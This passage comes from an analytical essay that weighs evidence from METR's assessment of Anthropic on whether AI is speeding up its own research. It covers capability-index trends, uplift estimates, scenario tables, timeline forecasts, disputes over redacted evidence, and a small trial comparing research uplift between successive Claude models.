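| Length of a development cycle | No estimate; METR used internal access dates only to place models on its chart | Unknown |
| Capability gained per year | AECI estimates and their ranges | Up, by about 1.9 times in the main analysis |
| AI's share of the research | Interviews, polls and METR's guess of 80%, but no figures for each stage of training | Up, by an uncertain amount |
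| Whether one cycle strengthens the next | No measurement; Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models | Unknown |

Capability, AI's share and efficiency seem to have moved in the direction expected under recursive self-improvement. The evidence on efficiency is not independent, because outsiders can only infer efficiency from the hardware and capability rows. If the AECI overstates the gain in capability, the inferred gain in efficiency will also be too high.

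The AECI slope already measures progress per year, so the missing cycle length matters much less than the missing evidence on repetition. METR measured one change in pace, and an observer needs at least one more to know whether the first helped cause the second.

### From one doubling to compounding

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. She argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger uplift for researchers, and that if this uplift compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

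Cotra estimates the uplift in three steps. First, better methods are only one source of capability, so they must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Second, researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speedup in methods, or about fourfold to ninefold. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra arrives at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls.

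The last step has a large effect. Suppose efficiency used to grow threefold a year and now grows ninefold, and that each doubling of efficiency makes further improvement twice as hard. After six months, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as it would have been at the old pace. Research output must then be 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5 times its old trend, to sustain the doubled rate. Squaring that gives a 12-fold labour uplift. After a year, the required uplift is 36-fold.

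Cotra's tenfold figure is therefore reasonable if AI had been driving the acceleration for only a few months, which fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. But the calculation assumes that research compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic increased compute along with labour, the required uplift after six months would be about 3.5-fold. The agreement with the polls also supports the figure only weakly, because staff who report being 12 times as fast may be producing much less than 12 times as much value.

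Even a real tenfold uplift would not show that the acceleration compounds. The following table compares four ways progress could continue, given a gain of 29 AECI points in the past year and an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

| What happens next | Points after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace doubles with each further 29 points | 14.5 | 29 | No limit |
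| The pace rises by 50% for the next 29 points, then by 25%, and so on | 10.9 | 21.8 | 47.1 |
| The pace stays at 29 points a year | 7.3 | 14.5 | 29 |
| The pace returns to the old trend | 3.8 | 7.7 | 15.3 |

In the first row, each 29-point gain takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then six weeks. All the later steps fit within one year, so a single doubling can lead to such an early date. The second row also begins with a real acceleration, but each increase in pace is half the size of the one before, and the pace never reaches 70 points a year. METR's data cannot distinguish the four rows because they all have the same past.

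New models should soon help to distinguish a continued fast pace from a second doubling. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher on the public index than Fable 5 had five months earlier. That is a pace of about 28 points a year, or 20 if a change in the scale accounts for three of the points. Either pace fits a continued fast pace better than a second doubling, but this is only one model, and much of the work on it must have come before METR finished its assessment.

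The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. All the authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

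Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so the update is a judgement about what such a speedup implies, not independent confirmation of a compounding process. The change in their forecasts is reasonable if they had expected AI to have little effect on progress by late 2026, since a large early effect makes a strong feedback loop more likely. But the loop's strength depends on how much each further gain adds, and METR's estimate provides little evidence about that. The early effect would also be much less surprising if the speedup were 1.4 instead of 2.

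Other forecasts based on Anthropic's data share this problem. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. Todd notes that this agrees with other methods, but two extrapolations can agree because both assume that the past year's trend at the same company will continue.

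### Redactions and incentives

Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the most compelling evidence while telling the public that AI may soon double its pace of progress. He contrasts this with OpenAI, which has published detailed data on how its agents perform in real research. METR also regrets the redactions, saying that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

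Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His argument is plausible for a description of a training method, but less persuasive for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which shows how fast a company is improving without revealing its methods.

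Even the full evidence might not resolve the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain. Publishing it would still let other analysts test those interpretations, as dprkay and Tadepalli did with the little that was available.

The timing gave Anthropic a financial interest in the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR while preparing for what could be the largest stock-market listing in history. Evidence of unusually fast progress might attract investors, but it might also alarm regulators. It also supports the case for slower development that Anthropic's chief executive was making in the same months.

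These incentives point in different directions, and METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic had also publicly estimated a smaller speedup than METR did, which one would not expect from a company trying to exaggerate it. The greater risk is selective access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR could not verify how the company had divided its compute. Brinsa nevertheless reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

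### Well-specified tasks and a single year

METR's conclusion concerns well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the scores of its newest models depend on fewer tests. Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with OpenAI's internal data suggests that progress on real research may be much slower. But he had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his figures do not directly contradict METR's.

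A speedup limited to well-specified tasks could still strengthen the feedback loop, because much of AI research consists of implementing ideas and making code faster, which are well-specified tasks. The AECI can even understate research progress, as it seems to have done for Model 2, the internal system that Mowshowitz discussed. The limitation to well-specified tasks matters most for choosing what to investigate, since people still make most of the important decisions.

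The objection that the period is too short is harder to answer. Anthropic released many models in the year to October 2026, but not every release was a separate cycle of the loop. If an idea takes nine months to reach researchers in a new model, a year allows little more than one complete cycle. The unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely than a single jump, but the new pace could be constant.

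A small trial shows how a company could directly measure how much a newer model speeds up AI research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model in eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

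Fable 5 scores 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public index, so the speedup is about 8% per point. That is close to the 9% inferred earlier from Anthropic's staff survey, and about half of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration under the same calibration. If the speedup applies only to labour, the gain in research effort is nearer 4%. One task with an easily measured result cannot represent a company's research, and the figure could be higher for newer models. But comparing successive models measures the link that METR had to leave open in its assessment, and does not depend on anyone's memory of working without AI.
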